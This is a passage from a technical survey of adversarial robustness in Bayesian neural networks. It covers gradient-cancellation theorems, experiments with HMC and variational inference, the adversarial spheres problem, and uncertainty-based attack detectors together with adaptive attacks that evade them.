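The theorem also sets no minimum size for the balls. If they are tiny, an attacker can push almost any image out of its ball and make the system reject it, though not make it confidently wrong. If balls of opposite classes are closer together than the attacker's budget, a small change can move an image from one to the other. The proof treats the new prediction as correct because a real example of that class is nearby. It assumes that natural inputs of different classes are further apart than the budget.

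Practical networks also fail to meet the other conditions. A softmax reaches 0 or 1 only with infinite logits, and a Gaussian prior, like weight decay, penalises the large weights that would bring it close to either value. Nobody can list every invariance of natural photographs. A missing invariance makes the network reject some valid images, which reduces coverage, but does not by itself create adversarial examples. Gal and Smith take the low uncertainty of convolutional networks on ordinary test images as a sign that they have most of the invariances they need. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, object that it is unclear how anyone could check this.

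Posterior uncertainty must also rise quickly enough away from the data. How quickly it rises depends on the architecture and the prior as well as the inference method. Even a Gaussian process can fail if uncertainty grows too slowly under its kernel, the function that measures how similar two inputs are.

Gal and Smith note that an ideal radial basis function network would also qualify, so the result is not specific to Bayesian networks. This fits with the very low confidence that Goodfellow and colleagues measured in a radial basis function network under FGSM.

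### HMC on images with a known density

To see how close HMC comes to the ideal, Gal and Smith built a dataset in which they could calculate how probable any image was. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to describe each MNIST digit with two numbers. They kept only the 0s, 1s and 4s and placed a small Gaussian bump on each digit's position in this two-dimensional space. They then drew 5,000 positions from the resulting density and decoded them into training images. The classes overlap a little, so the data break the assumption of unambiguous labels.

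When Gal and Smith attacked an ordinary LeNet on these images, the density fell as the attack went on, even while the images still looked like the original digits. In a LeNet sampled with HMC, mutual information was high where density was low, across a grid of decoded images. The theorem requires this relationship, but the experiment showed it only on the two-dimensional surface of images that the decoder can produce, while an attacker can change all 784 pixels independently.

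They tested that case with the momentum iterative method, a relative of PGD that had won a 2017 attack competition:

| | HMC, ε = 0.1 | HMC, ε = 0.2 | Ordinary network, ε = 0.1 | Ordinary network, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels changed by the attack | 14% | 32% | 52% | 97% |
| Labels changed by random noise | 10% | 23% | 3% | 3% |
| Average entropy after the attack | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
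| Average entropy after noise | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

At the larger attack budget, the ordinary network misclassified nearly every image with almost full confidence. Most of the HMC network's predicted labels stayed the same, and its confidence fell sharply. This result is among the most favourable early evidence that a good posterior can prevent confident mistakes.

The experiment has weaknesses, though. The HMC network was far more sensitive to plain noise than the ordinary one, so part of its uncertainty may reflect general fragility. Averaging entropy over all images also hides how many of the changed labels were predicted with high confidence. A stronger attack was also available. The experiment's attack drew one new posterior sample for each gradient step, whereas the standard adaptation attacks the prediction averaged over samples. Feng and colleagues later used the standard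 adaptation to break HMC networks on the real MNIST.

Gal and Smith blamed practical failures on approximate inference. Monte Carlo dropout gave low uncertainty in some regions far from the data, while HMC did not, and they concluded that the field needed better inference.

### Why gradients cancel in the average

Carbone and colleagues took a different route. To attack a Bayesian network with FGSM, they average the loss gradient over $T$ posterior samples:

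$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\Bigl(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_x L(x,w_t)\Bigr).$$

If the samples' gradients point in opposite directions, they add up to zero and the attacker has nothing to follow.

Suppose the data manifold is a thin sheet in pixel space and a network has zero loss everywhere on it. The loss then has no slope along the sheet, so any slope must be perpendicular to it. If natural images instead filled pixel space in every direction, there would be no perpendicular direction, and a network with zero loss on them would have no gradient for an attack to follow.

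The data don't determine the slope perpendicular to the sheet. Suppose a network fits the data perfectly and its output has perpendicular slope $v$ at some point on the sheet. Adding a function that is zero everywhere on the sheet but has perpendicular slope $-2v$ at that point gives a sum that fits the data just as well and has slope $-v$. A wide enough network can represent this sum. Under a flat prior, networks that fit the data equally well get equal posterior weight, so Carbone and colleagues concluded that the opposite slopes cancel.

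A posterior with two networks illustrates this. Let the data lie on a horizontal line, let $t$ be the distance above it, and let the logit for the right class be $4+20t$ in the first network and $4-20t$ in the second. On the line, both networks are 98% confident in the right class. An attacker who can see only the second network moves the input to $t = 0.3$, where that network is 88% confident in the wrong class. But the first network now gives the right class a probability of nearly 100%, so the average is still 56%. The two networks' slopes cancel at $t=0$, so the average has zero slope there, although each network alone is easy to fool.

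### From conjecture to proof

The last step of the 2020 argument has a gap. For every network with slope $v$ there is one with slope $-v$, but the slopes cancel exactly only if the posterior also gives the networks with slope $v$ the same total weight as those with slope $-v$. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same six researchers, describes the earlier claim as a conjecture and proves it for a special case.

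They use the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network with independent Gaussian priors behaves as a Gaussian process. For regression, the average prediction of a Gaussian process has a formula:

$$\bar z(x) = k(x)^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\, \mathbf{y},$$

where $k(x)$ lists the similarity of $x$ to each training input, $K$ holds the similarities among the training inputs, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\mathbf{y}$ holds the training labels. Only $k(x)$ changes as the attacker moves $x$. If the kernel is a function $g$ of the dot product $x\cdot x'$, its slope in a direction $v$ is

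$$g'(x\cdot x')\,(v\cdot x').$$

If the data lie in a flat subspace and $v$ is perpendicular to it, then $v\cdot x' = 0$ for every training input, and the average prediction has no slope in the direction of $v$. Bortolussi and colleagues extend the result to the kernels of infinitely wide networks and to classification.

The same calculation explains why single networks stay vulnerable. The slope in direction $v$ is uncorrelated with the function's values at the training points, so the labels give no information about it. Its distribution after training is therefore the same as under the prior, centred on zero and just as wide. Each sampled network has its own random slope, often a steep one, even though the average slope is zero. Bortolussi and colleagues also note that the variance of these slopes does not vanish.

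The two versions of the theorem differ in what they require:

| Condition | 2020 version | 2022 version | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Unlimited | Any amount, for perpendicular slopes | Finite |
| Width | Infinite | Infinite | Finite |
| Shape of the data | A smooth manifold | A flat subspace | Probably curved |
| Prior | Flat | Independent Gaussians | Usually Gaussian |
| Posterior | Exact | Exact | Approximate, with a limited number of samples |
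| Loss on the manifold | Zero | Zero, for the whole gradient to vanish | Above zero |

Flatness is a severe restriction. The 2022 proof does not cover even points on a circle, which form a one-dimensional manifold, because no direction in the plane is perpendicular to all of them. Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation on curved manifolds, which is reasonable but not part of the proof. They expect it because, for many kernels, only nearby training points affect a prediction, and a small enough patch of a curve is nearly straight.

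### How fast the slopes shrink in finite networks

Bortolussi and colleagues measured the slopes in a regression problem that suits the theorem perfectly. The data lie on a straight line through the origin of a plane, which is a flat subspace. They trained networks with one hidden layer, some with HMC and some with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and averaged the size of the slopes over 70 points on the line:

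| Hidden units | HMC, perpendicular slope | SGD, perpendicular slope | HMC, slope along the line | SGD, slope along the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.056 | 0.434 | 1.20 | 1.55 |
| 64 | 0.061 | 0.261 | 1.20 | 1.54 |
| 512 | 0.013 | 0.123 | 1.20 | 1.53 |

These HMC figures are for an assumed noise level of $\sigma = 0.4$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the perpendicular slope at 512 units was 0.048. Averaging helps, since the HMC slopes are several times smaller than the SGD ones. But the slope also fell with width in the SGD networks, which do not average over a posterior, so cancellation cannot be the only cause of the decrease.

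Carbone and colleagues had earlier reported a similar trend on MNIST. Single sampled networks had large gradients, but their average shrank towards zero over about 100 samples, faster with HMC than with variational inference. This evidence is harder to interpret because Feng and colleagues found that numerical overflow in the attack code had set many gradients to zero, and the same fault may have affected these measurements.

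A small gradient does not protect against FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign. If averaging shrinks the gradient to a millionth of its size but leaves it pointing in a harmful direction, FGSM still moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$. Both papers acknowledge this. The network is protected only if the gradients cancel exactly, or if what remains is so random that its sign is useless to the attacker, and the theorem guarantees neither for a finite network.

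### What a vanishing gradient leaves open

The theorem applies only to points on the manifold, and the gradient can become nonzero as soon as the attacker leaves it. In the two-network example, the averaged probability of the right class has zero slope at $t = 0$, but at $t = 0.05$ it already falls at a rate of about 0.39 per unit of $t$, which gives the attacker a gradient to follow. Many versions of PGD begin with a random step within the attack budget, which is enough to reach points where the gradient is nonzero. In this symmetrical example the average never drops below 50%, so the attack destroys confidence without changing the predicted label. The theorem does not guarantee this for other posteriors. In their regression problem, Bortolussi and colleagues found slopes away from the line that depended strongly on $\sigma$.

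Averaging cancels the slopes perpendicular to the manifold with any amount of data, but the slope along the manifold vanishes only if the loss is zero everywhere on it. A network trained on finite data gets some natural inputs wrong, and an attacker can move an input along the manifold towards them. Carbone and colleagues measured gradients on networks that were about 95% accurate on MNIST and 89 to 92% accurate on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, so there were many such inputs. There is no reason to expect averaging to cancel the slope along the manifold, because the training data push all the sampled networks towards the same answers there.

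Exact inference does not solve that problem. Bayesian linear regression has an exact posterior, yet *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) reports that a posterior built from an adversarial loss is consistently more robust than the classical one.

The theorem also doesn't cover gradient-free attacks. Bortolussi and colleagues tested one, ZOO, which estimates the gradient by querying the network at nearby points, and found it much less effective on Bayesian networks than on ordinary ones. But because ZOO still relies on an estimated gradient, this result is limited evidence about attacks that don't use one at all.

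Finally, an attacker may target the network's uncertainty instead of its loss. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes attacks on the predictive entropy of a variational network trained on MNIST. Raising the entropy of ordinary digits left the network nearly useless for telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A variational network does not meet the theorem's conditions, but even one that did would have no guarantee against this attack, because the theorem does not address the gradient of the entropy away from the data. The theorem does not address calibration either, since the average can be flat at any level of confidence, including on clean inputs that the network already gets wrong.

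### Whether the authors have answered their critics

Between 2020 and 2022, the researchers dealt with some of the theoretical objections by replacing the conjecture with a proof, the flat prior with a Gaussian one, and the requirement of unlimited data with a result that holds for any amount of data. To do this, they had to assume a flat subspace.

The robustness reported in their experiments disappeared when Feng and colleagues audited the code in 2024 and corrected the attacks. Däubener, Frank and colleagues had already pointed out in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) that attackers could break Bayesian networks, despite the theory, by approximating the gradient with several posterior samples.

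The journal version, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025), contains no reply to the audit in its main text, possibly because the journal accepted the article on 30 March 2024, before the audit appeared in April. The article reports lower robust accuracies than the 2020 paper, but it still presents the experiments as support for the theorem. Feng and colleagues do not dispute the analysis of the infinite limit, but they object that it does not seem to explain the robustness that the experiments had appeared to show.

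## Both techniques on a toy problem with a known answer

On real images nobody knows the exact posterior, or the right confidence for every input, so it is hard to tell why a method fails. In *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, Bekasov and Murray (2018) instead used a task with a known answer and a model small enough for accurate posterior sampling. They ran the same attack on models fitted with weight decay and with several kinds of Bayesian inference.

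### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

The data come from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018). Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space on one of two concentric spheres, which have radii 1 and 1.3 in the original version. A point's class is the sphere it lies on, with no label noise, so a perfect classifier would give every point a probability of 0 or 1.

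The attacker may move a point any distance along its own sphere, with no budget $\varepsilon$ to limit the change. The attack is PGD with a projection back onto the sphere after each step. The correct label depends only on the distance from the centre, so the attack never changes it. The attacked points also lie exactly on the data manifold, so the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie off the manifold cannot explain these examples.

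Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. It made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but the attack found mistakes on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The simpler model that Bekasov and Murray used makes it easier to see how this can happen. It is logistic regression on the squares of the coordinates:

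$$P(y=1 \mid x, w) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_i w_i x_i^2 + b\Bigr).$$

The sum of the squared coordinates is the squared distance from the centre, so equal weights give a spherical boundary, which is the right shape, while unequal positive weights give an ellipsoid. If we write the boundary as $\sum_i \alpha_i x_i^2 = 1$, the classifier is perfect only when every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1.

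Suppose half of the coefficients are 0.4 and half are 1.2, so that all 500 are outside the range. The length of a random point on the inner sphere is spread over all the coordinates, so its sum is close to the average coefficient, 0.8, and the classifier misclassifies fewer than one such point in a trillion. But an attacker can put the whole length on one coordinate with a coefficient of 1.2. This makes the sum 1.2, and the classifier assigns the point to the outer sphere.

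Gilmer and colleagues saw the same thing in a trained network with this kind of boundary. When they trained it on a million points, more than half of its 500 coefficients were outside the range, although they estimated its error rate at no more than about one in 100 billion. When they used unlimited data, all 500 were inside. They also started one network at a perfect solution and kept training it. The average loss fell further, but after 1,000 steps they could find mistakes with the attack.

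### The results

Bekasov and Murray trained on only 1,000 points and measured clean performance on 100,000 others. Then they searched the spheres for the point with the highest predicted probability of the wrong class. For methods that average many models, they also built a second ensemble in the same way and tested it on the adversarial points found for the first.

| Method | Average probability of the true class, clean data | Highest probability of the wrong class | Same attack, fresh ensemble |
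|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate with L2 penalty | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| Variational inference, hierarchical | 0.978 | 0.678 | 0.561 |
| Monte Carlo sampling | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| Monte Carlo sampling, symmetric prior | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

A perfect classifier would score 1 and 0 in the first two columns, and one that always answers 50% would score 0.5 in both.

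The point estimate is almost perfectly calibrated on clean data because it is nearly always certain and nearly always right. Ordinary Monte Carlo sampling has an average confidence of 0.976, so it is slightly underconfident if it also gets nearly every clean point right. Anyone choosing between the two by clean calibration would therefore pick the point estimate, which has 99.9% confidence in a wrong answer.

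The methods fall short for different reasons, which tests on deep networks rarely manage to separate.

### Weight decay penalises the right answer

The correct probabilities for the spheres are 0 and 1, and a network needs very large weights to get close to them. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that when a linear boundary separates the classes, gradient descent without a penalty increases the weights without bound. They grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, while their direction approaches that of the boundary with the widest margin. The spheres are linearly separable once the coordinates are squared. An L2 penalty stops the growth, so it keeps the network from reaching a solution known to be correct. The usual reason for a penalty is to avoid fitting noise, which doesn't apply here because the labels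 contain none.

For a similar problem in ordinary logistic regression, Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) recommend a Cauchy prior in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*. This prior has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so it tolerates an occasional large weight. They assume that a typical change in one input rarely shifts the logit by more than 5. That assumption is reasonable for survey data, but on the spheres all the weights need to be large together.

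Bekasov and Murray used a weak penalty in the experiment. Their prior had a standard deviation of 100 for each weight, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0.0001$. They write that careful regularisation did not help, but they give figures only for this setting.

Stronger decay might have done somewhat better. As in the linear models discussed earlier, it would turn the weights towards the line joining the class means, and in squared coordinates this line has the correct direction, with equal weights. But 1,000 points are too few to estimate the means precisely enough. For radii of 1 and 1.3, the random error in each weight would be about 18% by a rough calculation, which would leave around 80 of the 500 coefficients outside the range. The wrong class's logit at the worst point would then be larger than the right class's logit at a typical test point. Shrinking the weights would not change this,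 so no confidence threshold could reject the attacked point and keep the typical one.

### Three substitutes for the posterior

The Laplace approximation avoids confident mistakes by being unsure of everything. Here the region around the posterior's peak is flat, because many steep boundaries fit the training data equally well, so the fitted Gaussian is far too wide. Bekasov (2022), in *Accurate and reliable probabilistic modeling with high-dimensional data*, a PhD thesis that extends the experiment, gives a standard formula for the effect on a prediction whose logit has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$:

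$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

As an extreme case, suppose every weight keeps its prior standard deviation of 100 and the features have unit scale. The logit then has a standard deviation of about 2,200. With that much uncertainty, a mean logit of 20, which would otherwise give near certainty, gives a probability of only 50.4%.

Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, explain a related underconfidence in Gaussian process classifiers. In these models, the posterior peaks near zero but has most of its mass further out, so a Gaussian centred on the peak covers many functions that contradict the training labels.

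The 0.499 in the table can't be the true worst case. Averaging over a Gaussian centred on the point estimate always favours the same class as the point estimate, which is wrong on some inputs. The search must have missed those inputs, though with such a wide Gaussian the true maximum is probably only a little above 0.5.

The bootstrap fails in the opposite direction. It trains 1,000 models, each on a random resample of the training set, and averages their predictions. The average assigned the wrong class a probability of 96.1%, even though the bootstrap is often described as a rough approximation to the posterior. A fresh ensemble assigned it 95.7% on the same attack, so the attacker had found an error that the training method produces every time. Bekasov found that the bootstrap fails to explore some directions in the posterior, and averaging cannot reveal any disagreement in those directions.

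Variational inference gives figures close to those of Monte Carlo sampling, even though its Gaussian rules out the largest weights, and hence the steepest boundaries, which are closest to the truth. Bekasov and Murray also tried a hierarchical version, which learns the overall size of the weights separately from their direction. This version matched the posterior better, but its worst-case probability rose from 0.606 to 0.678. So a closer approximation to the posterior did not guarantee more resistance to attack on this task.

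### Accurate sampling and a better prior

Bekasov and Murray's most accurate Bayesian result used slice sampling, which, like HMC, draws from the true posterior if it runs for long enough. Each sample is a boundary that fits the training data. With only 1,000 points in 500 dimensions, most of the sphere is far from any training point, so the sampled boundaries can bulge in different places. They mostly give the same label to typical points, whose length is spread over many coordinates, but different labels to the points an attacker looks for. This reduces the highest probability of the wrong class from 0.999 to 0.558. The predicted label is still wrong, but a system that rejects predictions below 60% confidence would reject it.

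Clean confidence falls slightly for the same reason, since many validation points are also some way from the training data.

The drop to 0.205 on fresh samples suggests that the attacker was partly exploiting chance features of the first 1,000 samples, which is easy with 500 coordinates to adjust. The worst case for the exact posterior probably lies between the two figures.

The gap between the point estimate and both variational inference and sampling could be smaller than the table suggests, because a more thorough search might find worse points. An averaged prediction is hard to attack by gradient because the sigmoid goes flat when a model is very confident, so Bekasov and Murray used an easier objective for the first 300 steps before switching to the real one. For variational inference and sampling, they also cut the step size from 0.01 to 0.0001 because the search was unstable, and they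 stopped once progress stalled.

The last row changes the prior and keeps the sampling. An ordinary Gaussian prior centres every weight on zero. The new one centres them all on a shared value, which the model learns from the data:

$$w_i \sim N(\mu, \sigma_w^2), \qquad \mu \sim N(0, \sigma_\mu^2).$$

Now the weights can all be large together, and the prior mainly discourages them from differing, which suits a problem whose best boundary is a sphere. Confidence on clean inputs returns to 1.000. Even at the worst point found, the right class gets a probability of 66%, so the attack no longer produces a wrong label. In the thesis, Bekasov reports that an informed prior of this kind removes the calibration errors completely.

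Gal and Smith consider the extreme case, a model unchanged by rotation, for which one training point from each sphere is enough. The squared-coordinate model then has one shared weight and a bias. But the symmetric prior worked because Bekasov and Murray already knew the form of the answer. Although they point out that the data favour this prior, they tried it because of what they knew about the problem. Nobody has a comparable description of the answer for image classification, such as what makes a photograph show a cat.

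### From the spheres to neural networks

With a Gaussian prior, this model's posterior has a single peak, and the squared coordinates give the model the right family of boundaries in advance. Deep networks lack both advantages because their posteriors have many peaks and they have to learn their own features.

Bekasov tested how much the second difference matters by replacing the squared coordinates with features from a trained neural network and applying Bayesian inference only to the final layer. The tests covered a two-dimensional problem, the spheres and natural images. The protection disappeared because the network that computed the features was still vulnerable. If an attacker can make the features of one class look like those of the other, every sampled final layer receives the same misleading input. This is evidence against using a Bayesian final layer to save computation, but it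 does not show what accurate inference over all the weights would do.

Some failures on concentric spheres may also be specific to that dataset. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, studied a trained network that misclassifies every training point when the point is moved radially onto the other sphere. They traced this to networks relying on a point's direction instead of its distance from the centre. A larger bias term in the output layer removed the problem, as did enough training data. They concluded that the failure came from this dataset combined with a bias of the architecture, not from a deeper flaw in neural networks.

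The sphere's geometry also makes robustness unusually hard to achieve. Gilmer and colleagues prove that on a high-dimensional sphere, even rare errors must lie close to most points. A classifier that misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere has an error within about 0.1 of an average point, however its errors are arranged. They found no such constraint on MNIST, where they constructed a hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of the images at an average distance of 6.59. A real convolutional network with 0.7% error had mistakes at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows much greater robustness than ordinary training achieves.

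Unlike the usual attacks on images, this one searches the whole sphere for the worst point, which may be far from the attacker's starting point, so the 0.999 for weight decay is not a failure rate at any particular $\varepsilon$. The search also stays on the data manifold. FGSM and PGD on images can leave it, and the table doesn't show how any of the methods it lists would behave off the manifold.

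## Bayesian uncertainty as a detector of attacks

A detector only has to flag an attacked image, not classify it correctly, so that the system can refuse to answer. Bayesian averaging offers an obvious signal, the disagreement among posterior samples. If the samples disagree more on attacked images than on ordinary ones, a threshold on the disagreement will separate the two. Researchers reported encouraging tests of this idea in four papers in 2017 and 2018. All four covered Monte Carlo dropout, and one also covered three other approximations.

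### Early tests on digits and small photographs

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) trained convolutional networks with dropout but no weight decay on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. They ran each image through the network 50 times, with different units switched off each time, and measured uncertainty by the variance of the outputs. They used four attacks, FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM), JSMA and Carlini–Wagner. BIM repeats FGSM in small steps and is close to PGD, JSMA changes a few pixels a lot, and Carlini–Wagner searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. They used two versions of BIM, one that stopped as soon as the label changed and one that kept going well past that point.

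The table gives the share of images whose uncertainty was higher after the attack than before it:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| BIM, stopped at the first wrong label | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| BIM, continued well past it | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.5% | 92.9% |

Most of these figures favor the detector, but the longer BIM attack raised uncertainty on only 4% of the CIFAR-10 images, even though it was not designed to evade the detector. The attack probably pushed images far beyond the decision boundary, where nearly every pass gives the same wrong answer. The passes disagree close to the boundary, where switching off different units can change the prediction.

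The headline AUC of between 0.85 and 0.93 came from a detector that combined the uncertainty measure with a density estimate. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random attacked image above a random legitimate one, so 0.5 is guessing. The density estimate measures how close an image's features in the last hidden layer are to those of training images from the predicted class. Under the longer BIM attack on CIFAR-10, density fell for 98.8% of the images, so it could make up for the failure of the uncertainty measure.

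Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, used predictive entropy instead of variance. They mainly aimed to develop a new training objective for dropout networks, because ordinary variational inference tends to underestimate uncertainty. They tested it on MNIST, using fully connected networks with three hidden layers and running ten passes per image. Under FGSM, an ordinary network confidently mislabelled a digit that still looked like a 7. The dropout networks also gave wrong labels, but their entropy rose as the perturbation grew. Li and Gal then pushed digits towards the class 0 in up to 40 small steps. By the time a dropout network was confident in the new label, the image looked like a 0, which is how an ideal classifier would behave. They called these results initial and said much more research was needed.

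In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) compared the widest range of approximations. They trained four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST, using Monte Carlo dropout, two variational methods, and probabilistic backpropagation, which updates a Gaussian over the weights one observation at a time. For each network they measured predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio, which is the share of sampled predictions that differ from the most common one. All three measures rose under FGSM in all four networks. They also rose on images built to fool a separate, ordinary network.

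This attack was better designed than most of its time, because it used the loss of the prediction averaged over 100 samples. If $p_t$ is the probability that sample $t$ gives the true class and $L_t$ is that sample's loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{\sum_t p_t\,\nabla_x L_t}{\sum_t p_t}.$$

Samples that the attack has already fooled have a small $p_t$ and contribute little to the sum, so the attack concentrates on the samples that still classify the image correctly. An attack with many steps would therefore tend to fool the remaining samples one by one. FGSM doesn't benefit from this weighting because it takes a single step from the clean image, where almost every sample is correct and the weights are nearly equal. The rise in uncertainty that Rawat and colleagues saw may be due more to one-step attacks than to Bayesian networks.

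### Entropy and mutual information on cats and dogs

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, asked which measure of uncertainty a detector should use. Predictive entropy rises on legitimate but ambiguous images as well as on adversarial ones, which causes false alarms, whereas mutual information should stay low on the ambiguous images.

They also explained that plain variance had worked for Feinman and colleagues because it roughly approximates mutual information. Replacing $\log p$ with the first term of its series, $p-1$, reduces the formula for mutual information to the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. If two samples give one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the variances add up to 0.32, and the mutual information is 0.37 nats (0.53 bits).

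For a more realistic test, Smith and Gal took a ResNet already trained on a large image collection and retrained its last layers, with dropout, to tell cats from dogs. The detector had to separate attacked photographs from a mixture of clean and noisy ones, using 20 passes per image. These are the results at the larger of two budgets:

| Attack | Labels changed | AUC, entropy | AUC, mutual information |
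|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55% | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| BIM | 92% | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Momentum iterative method | 91% | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Smith and Gal concluded that only mutual information was useful and took the result as evidence that better inference would make networks harder to fool. Feng and colleagues later reran the experiment with corrected code. Even at face value, an AUC of 0.71 is weak, because it means that a random legitimate photograph looks more suspicious than a random attacked one 29% of the time.

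The entropy column matters more for confidence. An AUC of 0.05 is much worse than guessing and means that the averaged prediction was almost always more confident on an attacked photograph than on a legitimate one. Averaging over dropout samples did not prevent confident mistakes here. This may be partly because the sampled networks shared all their early layers, since Smith and Gal applied dropout only to the layers they retrained. Bekasov's tests on Bayesian final layers failed because the early layers were shared.

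Smith and Gal also pointed out that mutual information is limited as a detector because it can never exceed the predictive entropy. In a two-class problem, an attack that drives the averaged probability of the wrong class to 99% therefore also holds the mutual information to 0.08 bits or less. An attacker who raises the averaged confidence far enough defeats the detector without having to know it exists. This fits the results of Feinman and colleagues, where uncertainty caught attacks that stopped at the decision boundary but missed the one that continued past it.

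### An attack aimed at the dropout detector

All of these tests used attacks that ignored the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner also tested attacks that took it into account. They attacked ten detection methods, including the two that Feinman and colleagues had proposed, and considered attackers who do not know about the detector, attackers who know how it works but not its parameters, and attackers who know everything about it.

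Their version of the dropout detector ran each image through the network 30 times and computed

$$U(x) = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|p_t\|^2 - \Bigl\|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\Bigr\|^2 ,$$

where $p_t$ is now the whole list of class probabilities from pass $t$. This is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. The detector rejected an image if $U$ exceeded a threshold, which was 0.02 on MNIST.

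The detector did well against attackers who did not know about it. On MNIST it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of legitimate images. It caught 75% of examples from the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack. The 98.5% in the first table is higher because it counts every image on which uncertainty rose, including those that stayed below the detector's threshold. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught 95% of Carlini–Wagner examples, so its success did not depend on the simplicity of MNIST's digits.

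The first attempt at an adaptive attack failed. Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single function with an eleventh class, "adversarial", and searched for images that this function would assign to a chosen wrong class. The detector still caught 60% of them, which on its own would have made it look fairly robust. They traced the failure to the optimisation. $U$ depends on the softmax probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single setting could balance evading detection against keeping the change to the image small.

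Their second attempt left $U$ out of the objective altogether. They fixed $K$ random dropout masks, which gave them $K$ ordinary networks with logits $Z^{(1)},\dots,Z^{(K)}$, and looked for a small change that made every one of them choose the same target class $t$. The quantity to minimise, alongside the size of the change, was

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\Bigl(\max_{i\neq t}Z^{(k)}_i - Z^{(k)}_t,\; -\kappa\Bigr),$$

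where $\kappa$ sets how large a lead the target class should have. This attack fooled the detector 98% of the time.

The attack works because low variance means only that the passes give similar outputs, which can happen for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. If every pass gives the target class a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the lists $p_t$ all lie close together and $U$ is at most $\delta^2$. For example, if every pass gives the wrong class at least 86%, $U$ cannot exceed 0.0196, which is below the MNIST threshold. The attacker never sees the masks that the detector will draw, but they come from the same distribution as the $K$ practice masks. An image that the network misclassifies by a clear margin under enough practice masks will usually be misclassified under new ones too.

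The detector did make attacks harder. On MNIST, the average change an attack needed, measured by Euclidean distance, rose from 2.05 for an unprotected network to 3.68, close to the point where people would notice it. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the altered images remained indistinguishable from the originals. Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten defences that was "not completely broken", and they thought randomisation was the most promising direction for future work.

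They explained why the attack needs larger changes by comparing it with an attack on an unknown network, since a random mask is much like an unknown network. Adversarial examples that carry over from one CIFAR-10 network to another need changes about four times as large as examples built for a single network. Because examples can carry over, hiding the network's weights adds little protection. Examples built against one MNIST network fooled a second one, trained on different data, 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when the attacker increased the change by another 15%.

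The density estimate did worse on the photographs in CIFAR-10, where 80% of Carlini–Wagner examples had a higher density score than the original images, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector. On MNIST, an adaptive attack evaded the density detector with changes of average size 3.81. Carlini and Wagner broke the two signals separately and did not report an attack on the combined detector.

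### Gaps in dropout uncertainty

Smith and Gal blamed the remaining weakness on dropout rather than on the Bayesian approach. To see where a dropout network was uncertain, they compressed MNIST into two dimensions with an autoencoder, decoded points across the whole plane back into images, and measured mutual information on each. The uncertainty estimates were sensible near the digits, but there were holes beyond the clusters of training data where the network was confident about nonsense images. It confidently classified one shapeless scrawl as a 2.

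Gal and Smith found no such holes in a network sampled with HMC. Dropout's holes probably arise because it explores the posterior around a single peak. Its samples are all variations on one trained network, so they can extrapolate in the same way to inputs where networks from other peaks would disagree.

Other approximations also miss some abnormal inputs. In tests by Rawat and colleagues, probabilistic backpropagation gave highly confident predictions on some kinds of random noise that contained no digit.

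Gal and Smith used the holes to build an attack that needs no gradients. It queries the network across the two-dimensional map and keeps the points that are far from any training image but have low mutual information. The network gave more than 90% confidence to 76% of the nonsense images this attack produced, compared with 60% for FGSM, though the sample was only 15 images.

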